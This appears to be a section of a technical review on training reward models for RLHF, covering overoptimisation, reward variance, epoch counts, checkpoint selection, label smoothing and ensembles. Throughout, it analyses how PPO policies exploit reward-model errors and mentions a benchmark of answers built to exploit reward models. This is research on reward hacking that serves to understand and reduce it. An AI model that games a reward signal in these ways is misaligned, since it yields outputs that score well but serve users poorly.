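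Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this raised the largest KL divergence tested from about 6 to about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also improved the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation.

Scores on individual prompts change less regularly than the averages. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

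Noise in the proxy's scores explains only part of the curve. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Memorised label noise would lower this fraction, but the fraction never becomes negative, so noise of this kind cannot make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but beyond some length the extra words no longer help.

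Gao and colleagues' experiments with KL penalties help to separate errors of scale from errors of ranking. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much as ending training sooner would. If this holds generally, a reward model that makes every margin too wide moves the policy further along the curve, and a larger β or a shorter run can correct that. Wrong rankings change the curve itself. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that the result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they used no KL penalty in their other experiments.

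The paper doesn't report how many epochs the main proxies trained for, but it was probably one, because a footnote describes a test with four epochs "instead of 1". The extra epochs in that test didn't change the gold score. The curves therefore show the effects of model size and dataset size, not of repeated epochs. Unlike human labels, the labels also had no random noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred.

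### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also be a poor teacher because it separates answers too little. The covariance in the three-answer example shrinks towards zero if the scores are almost equal, even when their order is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for policies trained by following the gradient in very small steps. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

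V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. If V is eight times smaller, this lower bound doubles. The reason is that the gradient nearly vanishes when all the likely answers have about the same score. The higher derivatives nearly vanish too, so training cannot quickly pick up speed.

A second theorem concerns a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. It shows that improving this policy can take arbitrarily longer with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model improves the policy faster because it scores one good answer far above all the others.

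Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This preserved every ranking but nearly eliminated the score differences between answers to those prompts. Pythia-2.8B improved much more slowly with these perfectly accurate scores than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. Early in training, one of the imperfect models worked better than the original ArmoRM scores. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

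Variance predicted the rise in the reward used for training fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across five sets of experiments. It predicted true reward less reliably, with a correlation of 0.83 for Pythia-2.8B but only 0.26 to 0.41 in four sets of experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy. Each set compared only a handful of reward models.

High reward variance does not make up for low accuracy. When a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy was trained with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance. Training with it raised its own score by 0.47 but the true reward by only 0.11. Training with a more accurate reward model that had lower variance raised that model's score by 0.32 and the true reward by 0.18. For best-of-N, variance does not matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

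These results suggest that stopping reward model training too early could harm policy optimisation. An undertrained reward model has narrow margins and may give the policy's answers nearly equal scores. A smaller β or normalised scores would correct this if all the margins were too small by the same factor, but not if training had separated the obvious pairs and left the subtle ones almost tied. The gradients in *When Distance Distracts* suggest that such uneven separation can happen. A policy's answers to one prompt often resemble each other, so many of the comparisons between them could be subtle.

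This is an inference. Razin and colleagues trained all their own reward models for one epoch, so they did not test undertraining. They also normalised the scores across prompts, so a uniformly small scale would not have shown up. Their altered ArmoRM scores do show that this normalisation does not help when scores are nearly flat on only some prompts.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for between 2 and 5,730 updates to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers, then used them in PPO to train small T5 language models. On all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Rewards from these moderately accurate models also varied more during training for relevance and completeness, as the work on variance would predict, but varied less for factuality.

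Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. That is hard to reconcile with those models having the highest accuracy on test data, unless they overfitted in ways that only caused errors on answers unlike the test data. Other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate, scored the final policies, so scoring errors may explain some of the apparent advantage of moderately accurate reward models. The study reports training length in updates, not epochs, so it cannot show whether the reward models that produced better policies were trained for less or more than one epoch.

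## Policies trained on reward models with different numbers of passes

After their sweep over epochs, Malik and colleagues picked 17 reward models and trained a policy on each with PPO. Some of these reward models differ only in how many epochs they trained for, so the runs are a small but direct test of whether extra epochs affect the policy.

### PPO and best-of-16 on RewardBench 2's reward models

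Every run started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used prompts from the Tulu preference mix. The policy's learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ and β was 0.05. The team scored each policy by its average over nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. The starting policy scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained directly on the same preference data, scored 60.3.

For the best-of-16 scores, Tulu 3 8B SFT answered prompts from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The PPO and best-of-16 averages cover different tasks, so a PPO score of 60 cannot be compared with a best-of-16 score of 52.

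Four pairs of reward models have the same starting model, data and learning rate but different numbers of epochs:

| Starting model and training data | Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning, both mixes | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 59.9 → 59.8 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 60.1 → 59.6 | 52.2 → 51.2 |
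| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 60.7 → 60.2 | 51.5 → 48.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork mix | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 49.2 → 50.0 |

Best-of-16 results moved in the same direction as the benchmark score in all four pairs. The reward model chose slightly better answers where a second epoch raised the benchmark score, and worse ones where further epochs lowered it. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark and best-of-16 was 0.87.

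PPO's score, by contrast, fell in all four pairs, including the one where the benchmark score rose by 3.9 points, but most of the drops were tiny.

### How much the PPO results can show

Malik and colleagues conclude that training a reward model for several epochs "does not inherently hurt downstream performance". Checking this against the data first requires an estimate of how much PPO scores vary by chance. Two reward models trained on the Tulu mix with the same listed settings led to PPO scores of 59.5 and 60.3. Another such pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, led to 54.5 and 55.8. These two pairs suggest that the difference between two otherwise identical runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

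Three of the four falls are well inside that range, and the Skywork fall of 1.5 points is not far outside it. The average fall is 0.65 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. The true average effect could be anything from a gain of about 0.4 points to a loss of about 1.7, and even this interval is too narrow, because two repeats give only a crude estimate of the noise. PPO improved the policy by about 6 points in total, so a loss of 1.7 would matter.

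A bigger problem is that PPO scores barely differ between reward models of very different quality. Nine of the reward models were from the Tulu family and had trained on data that included the Tulu mix with its labels intact. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but all nine PPO scores were between 59.5 and 60.7. The highest PPO score came from the second-worst reward model of the nine, which had trained for one epoch at the highest learning rate. If a 19-point difference in benchmark score has no visible effect on the policy, the few points gained or lost in a second epoch will not have one either.

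The PPO test does detect a really bad reward model. As a control, the team trained three reward models on data with flipped preferences:

| RewardBench 2 score | PPO score | Change from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | 56.4 | +2.3 |
| 21.9 | 54.2 | +0.1 |
| 6.1 | 38.0 | −16.1 |

A score of 21.9 is close to random guessing, and training with that reward model left the policy's performance unchanged. The reward model that scored 6.1 mostly rated wrong answers above correct ones, and training with it ruined the policy. No number of epochs in the sweep lowered the reward model's score nearly as far, and three epochs at the highest learning rate still gave 49.8.

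Compared with its one-epoch counterpart, that last reward model lost 3.5 points in best-of-16 but only 0.5 in PPO. This is plausibly because PPO averages over many answers to many prompts. If the errors on different prompts push the policy in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, while the small preference for better answers adds up. In best-of-16, the reward model selects one answer per prompt and the user receives it, so errors don't cancel.

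### What the reported scores leave out

Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run rather than the final policy, so their scores don't show overoptimisation that sets in late in a run. A policy that reaches 60 and stays there would get the same reported score as one that reaches 60 and drops to 55 by the end of training. Extra epochs of reward model training could therefore make the decline start earlier or become larger without changing the published score.

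Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the scores a little. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each measurement had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring one would score about 0.8 points too high. This bias affects all the runs, so it matters less for comparisons between them than for the comparison with the DPO model.

The published scores are the right scores for a developer who evaluates checkpoints during PPO and stops at the best, but they are less informative for someone who trains for a fixed number of steps.

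The scores also measure task performance, not whether people prefer the answers, and nobody compared the policies' replies side by side. A reward model that has memorised individual tastes might still reward correct arithmetic and working code, so the harm could be in tone, length or emphasis, which would barely affect a task average.

The same reward models do provide some evidence about human judgement. Malik and colleagues also tested them on PPE, a benchmark that includes people's votes between answers in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chat models:

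| Training data and learning rate | Epochs | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Both mixes, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 61.9 → 61.8 |
| Skywork mix, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 61.0 → 61.1 |
| Tulu mix, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 62.6 → 60.6 |
| Tulu mix, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 62.5 → 59.5 |

A second epoch made no difference to the reward model's agreement with people at the two lower rates. A third epoch lowered agreement by 2 points at the lowest rate, and going from one epoch to three lowered it by 3 points at the highest. These drops are probably real, because the two repeated pairs differed by only 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure. The nine-task average fell by half a point, which does not reveal the drops in agreement. It is unknown whether they carried over to the policies.

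The case for a second epoch is weaker here than on the benchmark. In the first pair, the second epoch added 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 and at most a little in best-of-16, but it did not improve agreement with human votes or PPO results. On task scores, it is fair to say that training for two epochs "does not inherently hurt", but the results do not show that the second epoch improved a policy.

Other choices mattered more than the number of epochs. The three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored high on the benchmark (69.4 to 72.9) and highest in best-of-16 (54.7 to 56.4), but their PPO scores were only 54.5 to 56.4. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's starting model and the policy, and lowering β to 0.0325 did not eliminate the gap. The mismatch lowered PPO scores by around 4 or 5 points, about three times the largest difference between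 runs that varied only the epochs. The two Skywork reward models also had a mismatch, because their training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. The fall from 58.5 to 57.0 between them, the largest in the comparison, is therefore weak evidence of what a second epoch does under better conditions.

### Stopping reward models at different points

The accuracy paradox that Chen and colleagues reported is also relevant to training length. They plot each reward model by its number of updates and its accuracy, so the models apparently differ in accuracy because training stopped at different points, not because the data differed.

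The experiment used QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training examples. The reward models were based on Longformer, a language model for long texts. Separate models judged the final policies:

| Task | Updates | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
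| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

The reward models at the lower ends of these ranges were barely trained. A model cannot learn much about factuality in two updates, so the 64% accuracy probably reflects uneven class sizes. The finding that moderate accuracy works best is therefore mostly about undertrained and fully trained reward models.

The judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models tested, so when a judge and a reward model disagreed, only human ratings could have shown which was right.

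Chen and colleagues' method of converting judgements into rewards also limits what the experiment can show about overconfidence. A positive relevance verdict received a reward of 0.3 and a negative one −0.3, while the values for factuality were 0.5 and −0.5. With these fixed rewards, longer training could change a verdict but not the size of its reward, so the wider margins that repeated passes cause in a Bradley-Terry model could not affect the policy. Only the completeness model gave a continuous score.

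The policies also moved different distances from their starting point. For factuality and completeness, the best-performing reward model produced a higher average KL divergence than the most accurate one, so some of its advantage may come from stronger optimisation rather than a better reward signal. For relevance, the most accurate model produced the higher divergence. The team used a KL coefficient of 0.3, interrupted training if the divergence passed 20, and chose the best policies from regular evaluations. Choosing policies this way could again hide a later decline. The listed settings include a single random seed. The T5 policies are small and old by current standards, and Chen and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and larger models.

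### How well accuracy predicts the policy

If reward model accuracy reliably predicted policy quality, developers could choose the number of epochs from held-out accuracy and skip the PPO runs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) tested how well accuracy predicts policy quality, using ten reward models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The models differed in the share of training labels flipped at random, not in how long they trained.

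Each of the ten took a turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The team then compared a policy trained on the proxy with a policy trained on the gold model under the same settings:

ratio = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)].

J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy trained on the proxy and π* the policy trained on the gold model. If training on the gold model raises the gold score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.75, so the proxy's errors have reduced the possible gain by a quarter.

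The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench prompts and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Choosing the most accurate proxy was reasonable but far from safe. Under PPO, the policy trained on it had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by coming second every time.

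These correlations cover a wide range of label noise, but Wen and colleagues found that policy quality still varied considerably among reward models with similar accuracy. An extra epoch usually changes accuracy by a few points at most, so a comparison between one epoch and two falls in the range where accuracy predicts policy quality least well.

They also worked out what accuracy should imply if the proxy's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise. Let d be the share of each extra point of proxy score that is a real improvement. They calculated the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form:

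accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π,

where π is the number 3.14 and not the policy. At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent improvement is real. At 72%, only 41% is. Under these assumptions, losing three points of accuracy to overfitting would cost almost a fifth of the real gain per point of reward. Accuracy here means agreement with the gold model, so the formula does not apply directly to agreement with noisy human labels.

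Several reward models departed from this curve in the best-of-N experiments. The gold score hardly fell with further optimisation when the unflipped model was the gold model, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the gold model had been trained on 15% flipped labels, even though some of these combinations of proxy and gold model had similar accuracy. Independent noise cannot cause such a fall, so there must have been another kind of error that accuracy did not measure.

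How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on which answers the test pairs contain. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred answer ranked near the top and the other in the middle. For best-of-N, it predicted best when the pair had a middling answer and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes among good answers do more harm. A second epoch that mainly widens the margins on easy pairs would not correct those mistakes.

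Using answers from the policy's own model did not consistently improve the prediction. It raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64. This seems to conflict with the large gap that Razin and colleagues found between accuracy on dataset answers and accuracy on the policy's answers. The choice of reward models may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues compared models trained on different sources of answers, whereas those of Wen and colleagues differed only in label noise, so none had an advantage on a particular source.

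Calibration was the weakest predictor of the outcome. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had a correlation of 0.17 with the outcome for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. These low correlations are weak evidence that overconfidence from repeated passes would be harmless in a PPO run with a KL penalty (β = 0.05), because Wen and colleagues set the penalty to zero, which left exaggerated margins with no penalty to outweigh. Their training loss also included a regularisation term on the squared scores, which may have kept the spread of scores similar across the ten models.

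*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm to a policy trained by gradient steps, and that some even help. It therefore proposes versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually correlated better with the policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

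### Passes over preference pairs in DPO

In DPO, every pass over the preference pairs trains the policy itself. The loss has the same form as a reward model's, −log σ(margin), but the margin comes from the policy's own probabilities:

margin = β · (log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]),

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the other one. A pair with a single label still has no finite best margin, so further passes keep pushing the two answers apart. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.8 means that the policy has multiplied the odds in favour of the preferred answer by about 3,000. A margin of 4 means a factor of more than 10¹⁷. A developer who finds that a reward model is overconfident can raise β before starting PPO, but in DPO the overconfidence is already in the policy's weights. On the other hand, standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the policy does not generate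 new ones in search of a reward model's mistakes.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tested one to three epochs with a variant of DPO. Each of their preference pairs came with a rationale, a short explanation by a language model of why one answer was better. The loss rewarded the policy for predicting the rationale as well as for separating the answers. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policy's answers with those of an ordinary DPO policy:

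| Epochs | Win rate, general rationales | Win rate, detailed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |

The error on these figures is just under 3 points, so the extra epochs had no measurable benefit or clear harm. Just and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the preferences in one epoch. However, the ablation varied the number of epochs only for the rationale method, not for ordinary DPO. Predicting the rationales is a form of imitation, which may have made the policy less sensitive to repeated preference labels.

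In other experiments, Just and colleagues found that a DPO policy can get worse with more data, even when each training run lasts only one epoch. On UltraFeedback, where the preferred answers are longer on average, ordinary DPO did worse against its starting model as the training set grew. They attribute this to overfitting and a bias towards long answers. The bias cannot come only from the labels, because DPO produced answers of about the same length after training on the Orca dataset, where the preferred answers were shorter.

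### Repetition in training on demonstrations

Repetition has a much better record when a model learns to imitate worked examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on long written-out solutions produced by other models. They kept the number of updates fixed at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those updates covered. Their tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average accuracy was:

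| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repeating a small dataset worked far better than a single pass over a large one, even though the team had chosen the learning rate that was best for the single pass. Meanwhile, the loss on unseen solutions rose substantially. By the 32nd epoch, the models predicted every next token of their training solutions correctly. Olmo's accuracy then levelled off, but the smallest model's accuracy had peaked at eight epochs and fell by more than half by epoch 128.

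Much of the improvement seems to come from models learning to finish their solutions. Only 24% of the generated solutions were finished after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32, and an unfinished solution cannot be correct. Dividing Olmo's accuracy by these rates suggests that about 72% of the finished solutions were correct after one epoch and about 44% after 32. The model presumably learns to finish solutions to easier problems first, so this drop does not mean that its reasoning got worse. The higher completion rate could account for the entire gain in accuracy. Kopiczko and colleagues identify the link with completion but leave fully explaining why repetition helps as an open problem.

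There are several reasons not to expect the same from reward models. A demonstration contains thousands of tokens, and training on it repeatedly can teach a model habits that apply to every problem, such as ending with an answer. A preference label carries at most one bit of information, and once a reward model has memorised it, another pass mostly widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

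Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems. A reversed preference label has no similar benefit to offset the error, since it teaches the reward model to score the worse answer higher.

Held-out loss also means something different for a reward model than for a model trained by imitation. An imitation-trained model can assign a low probability to a particular unseen solution and still solve the problem, because a problem has many valid solutions. A reward model's held-out loss measures its confidence in the kind of comparisons it is used to make. PPO can also exploit a reward model's errors, whereas answering questions with an imitation-trained model involves no optimisation against its errors.

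## Ways to stop earlier or make extra passes useful

A developer can save the reward model's weights at regular intervals during training, then compare these checkpoints and keep the best one, so the number of epochs doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Other methods change the labels, the data or the number of reward models so that further training does less harm.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

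Held-out loss takes little compute to measure, but a developer who stops training when it rises may do so while the ranking is still improving. One remedy is to multiply each checkpoint's margins by the constant that gives it the lowest held-out loss, compare the checkpoints after this rescaling, and multiply the selected checkpoint's scores by its constant before PPO.

A reward model's validation loss may not predict what happens to the policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained reward models with 44 million parameters on the same data with different random seeds, and used each one for best-of-N sampling. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, but others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so this is weak evidence about the large rises that several extra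 epochs can cause.

The same problem occurs in DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports an experiment in which higher evaluation losses accompanied better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss would have selected an inferior policy. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, the team ran preference tuning for one epoch, varied the learning rate and dataset size, and chose checkpoints by their results on a suite of tests and by reading some of the answers. They varied the dataset size because stopping early had proved important, which suggests that even one full pass over the available pairs may be too much.

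For a reward model that will be used in best-of-N, the developer can measure best-of-N results directly, and this is cheaper than it sounds. The policy writes N answers to each test prompt once, and people or a checking program rate them once. Each checkpoint then only has to score the same answers. Coste and colleagues used a formula that gets the expected result for every smaller n from this one set. Sort the N answers by the checkpoint's score. If n of them are drawn at random, the answer in position i from the bottom has the highest score with probability

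C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the true qualities in the same order are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, best-of-2 has an expected quality of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for an answer picked at random.

PPO has no such shortcut, because each reward model checkpoint would need its own policy training run. With limited compute, a developer can at most narrow the choice to two or three checkpoints and run PPO on those.

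Some projects decide when to stop without using held-out data. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning outside language models, stops training the reward model once the training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. It doesn't fix the number of epochs because the amount of data varies from round to round and preferences take longer to learn than rankings based on demonstrations. This rule would be risky with a large language model, since the training loss drops again at the start of each new epoch because the model has memorised individual pairs.

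### Which prompts and annotators to hold out

All the pairs from one prompt belong on the same side of the training-validation split. Otherwise some validation pairs contain answers from the training set, and memorising those answers raises validation accuracy. The same applies to annotators, which is why Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole users. In InstructGPT, accuracy was almost 3 points lower on new labellers than on those who supplied the training data, and a split that mixes labellers would hide a gap like that.

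Neither precaution reveals shortcuts that run through a whole dataset, such as the recognisable styles of the chat models in PRISM. A developer could test for reliance on these styles by holding out every answer from a few of the chat models. Developers could also test for known weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tests whether eight public reward models prefer good answers to answers designed to exploit a reward model. On average, each model preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time, but several fell below 50% on particular attacks.

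Stiennon and colleagues also filtered their validation labels. For each labeller, they found the confidence a label needed to agree with the researchers 80% of the time on average, and they used only labels above that threshold to choose reward models. Cleaner labels make it easier to tell two checkpoints apart. But the filter also removes close comparisons, where memorised noise is likely to distort the ranking most.

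### How selection overfits the validation set

The differences between checkpoints are often smaller than the noise in a validation set. Suppose two checkpoints rank 10% of 2,000 validation pairs differently. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.10/2,000), or 0.7 points. To detect a true gain of half a point at two standard errors, the developer would need about 16,000 pairs, a fifth of a typical 80,000-pair dataset.

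Comparing many candidates makes this worse. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds for their reward models, because the order of the data and the initial weights of the last layer affected the results. If twenty equally good candidates differ as in the example above, the best score among them will be about 0.9 points too high, nearly as much as the team gained by doubling their dataset.

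The usual protection is a second held-out set that isn't used to choose the checkpoint. Stiennon and colleagues set aside 1,913 posts for choosing models and left them out of the final evaluations. Zhu and colleagues likewise chose checkpoints on a validation set and reported the loss on a separate test set. A second set gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint but doesn't improve the choice. Comparing fewer checkpoints can improve it, as can keeping the earlier of two checkpoints when the difference between their scores is within the noise.

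A single checkpoint can also be misleading if it comes from an unstable phase of training. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the reward model's learned thresholds between grades of preference stayed stable for long stretches and then shifted abruptly. Scores were less reliable during the shifts, so the team took its results only from stable phases.

### Iterative data smoothing

Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the labels between epochs so that training can continue for longer. Every pair has a label y between 0 and 1, the target probability for the answer that the annotator preferred. It starts at 1. Each epoch then has two steps:

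1. Update the model on the current labels, using the loss −y · log σ(m) − (1 − y) · log σ(−m), where m is the preferred answer's margin.
2. Move each label part of the way to the model's prediction: new y = (1 − γ) · y + γ · σ(m).

The label step γ sets how far the labels move. (Zhu and colleagues call it β, the usual symbol for the KL weight.)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the margin is σ(m) − y, which is zero at m = log(y / (1 − y)). Unlike a hard label, a soft label therefore has a finite best margin. With the γ of 0.7 that Zhu and colleagues used for language models, one label update has these effects:

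| Margin after the first epoch | Model's prediction | New label | Best margin for the new label | Gradient size, old label | Gradient size, new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.47 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

In the first row, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.78. The second epoch still widens the margin, but less than a third as strongly, and only until it reaches 1.28. In the second row, the model gave the annotator's choice a probability below 0.5, and the new label is close to 0.5. In the third row, the probability was lower still, and the new label favours the other answer, as it does whenever that probability is below 2/7.

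Reversing a label is useful if the annotator made a mistake. But reward models also mispredict many genuine preferences, such as those for short answers or disclaimers, and smoothing will overwrite these too. The weight of the annotator's judgement in the label falls to 30% in the second epoch, 9% in the third and under 3% in the fourth, so later epochs train the model almost entirely on its own earlier predictions.

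Zhu and colleagues justify the method with the bandit model. For answers with many comparisons, the scores adjust faster than the labels and end up close to the true preference rates. For answers with few comparisons, the labels move towards a tie before the scores have changed much. Their theorem requires the product of γ and the number of label updates to stay far below 1. This was realistic in their bandit simulation, where γ was 0.001, but with γ at 0.7 the product passes 1 at the second update, so the theorem doesn't explain the results for language models.

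In the equations that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the scores and labels stop changing only when all scores are equal and every label is one half. A model that followed these equations for long enough would lose everything it had learned, so the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

The proof does assume that both answers in a pair win some of their comparisons. When a pair has only one label, the same equations can also come to rest at a positive margin, where

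m · (1 + e^m) = speed of the score updates / speed of the label updates.

If the scores move ten times as fast as the labels, the margin stops at 1.6, which corresponds to a prediction of 84%. A real reward model is between the two cases, because most pairs have one label but share features with pairs that have conflicting labels.

Zhu and colleagues tried a variant that avoids the problem in theory. It keeps the labels unchanged and gives less weight to pairs on which the model is unsure, and the true rewards are one of the points where training can settle. In preliminary experiments it did worse than the original method and also overfit.

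### Smoothed labels and PPO

The main test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, relabelled with the 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary training on these pairs had overfit after one to two epochs, but with smoothing the test loss kept falling until training converged. Larger models improved more after the first epoch, perhaps because their predictions made better labels.

Zhu and colleagues still found it helpful to go back to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a poor set of labels in one epoch could damage the model.

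They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO and scored it with the 6-billion-parameter model. The true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one. Both reward models were the checkpoints with the lowest evaluation loss, so the ordinary one already had the benefit of early stopping. Because the experiment compares two training methods, it can't show what a second or third epoch of ordinary training would have done to the policy.

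More surprisingly, the two methods differed little in loss or accuracy on Reddit summaries, but the policies still ended up with clearly different true rewards. A developer looking only at held-out results would have had almost no reason to prefer either reward model.

Part of the advantage may come from the scale of the scores. Soft labels narrow the margins between scores, which at a fixed KL weight (0.001 here) would delay overoptimisation even if the ranking were no better. Comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence, or after normalising the scores, would help separate the effect of scale from that of better ranking. The policy was also very small, and a model supplied all the labels.

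### Soft labels and two stages of data

The team behind *Command A*, at the company Cohere, responded to the collapse on a second epoch by training on different data instead of repeating the same pairs. Both stages used soft labels, but little else was the same:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 4 million, lower quality | About 350,000, high quality |
| Source of labels | Several reward models together | Strength of human preference, several models together, or fixed values |
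| Highest learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |

The first stage lasted one epoch. In the second stage, the most trusted pairs had a fixed label of 0.999 and the most trusted ties had a fixed label of 0.5. If the models' label for a pair contradicted the human annotation, the team moved the pair to the first stage.

In practice, a label of 0.999 is almost the same as a hard label, because its best margin is log(999) = 6.9, which few pairs would reach in a couple of passes. A label of 0.5 has a much larger effect, since it penalises any margin between the two scores. Labels based on the strength of a preference fall in between. At a label of 0.7, the best margin is 0.85, so further training would shrink a margin that had already reached 3.

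The final reward model scored 92.7% on the original RewardBench. The report has no comparison with a single stage, hard labels or a second epoch at the lower learning rate, so it is unknown how much each change contributed.

Putting doubtful pairs into an earlier stage fits what Stiennon and colleagues found when they tried to clean their training data. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

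### Combining several reward models

Stiennon and colleagues trained several seeds and kept the best. An ensemble keeps them all and combines their scores. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with five reward models:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

Suppose that one of the five has badly overrated answer C:

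| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Answer C | 5, 0, −1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | −1 | −1.2 |

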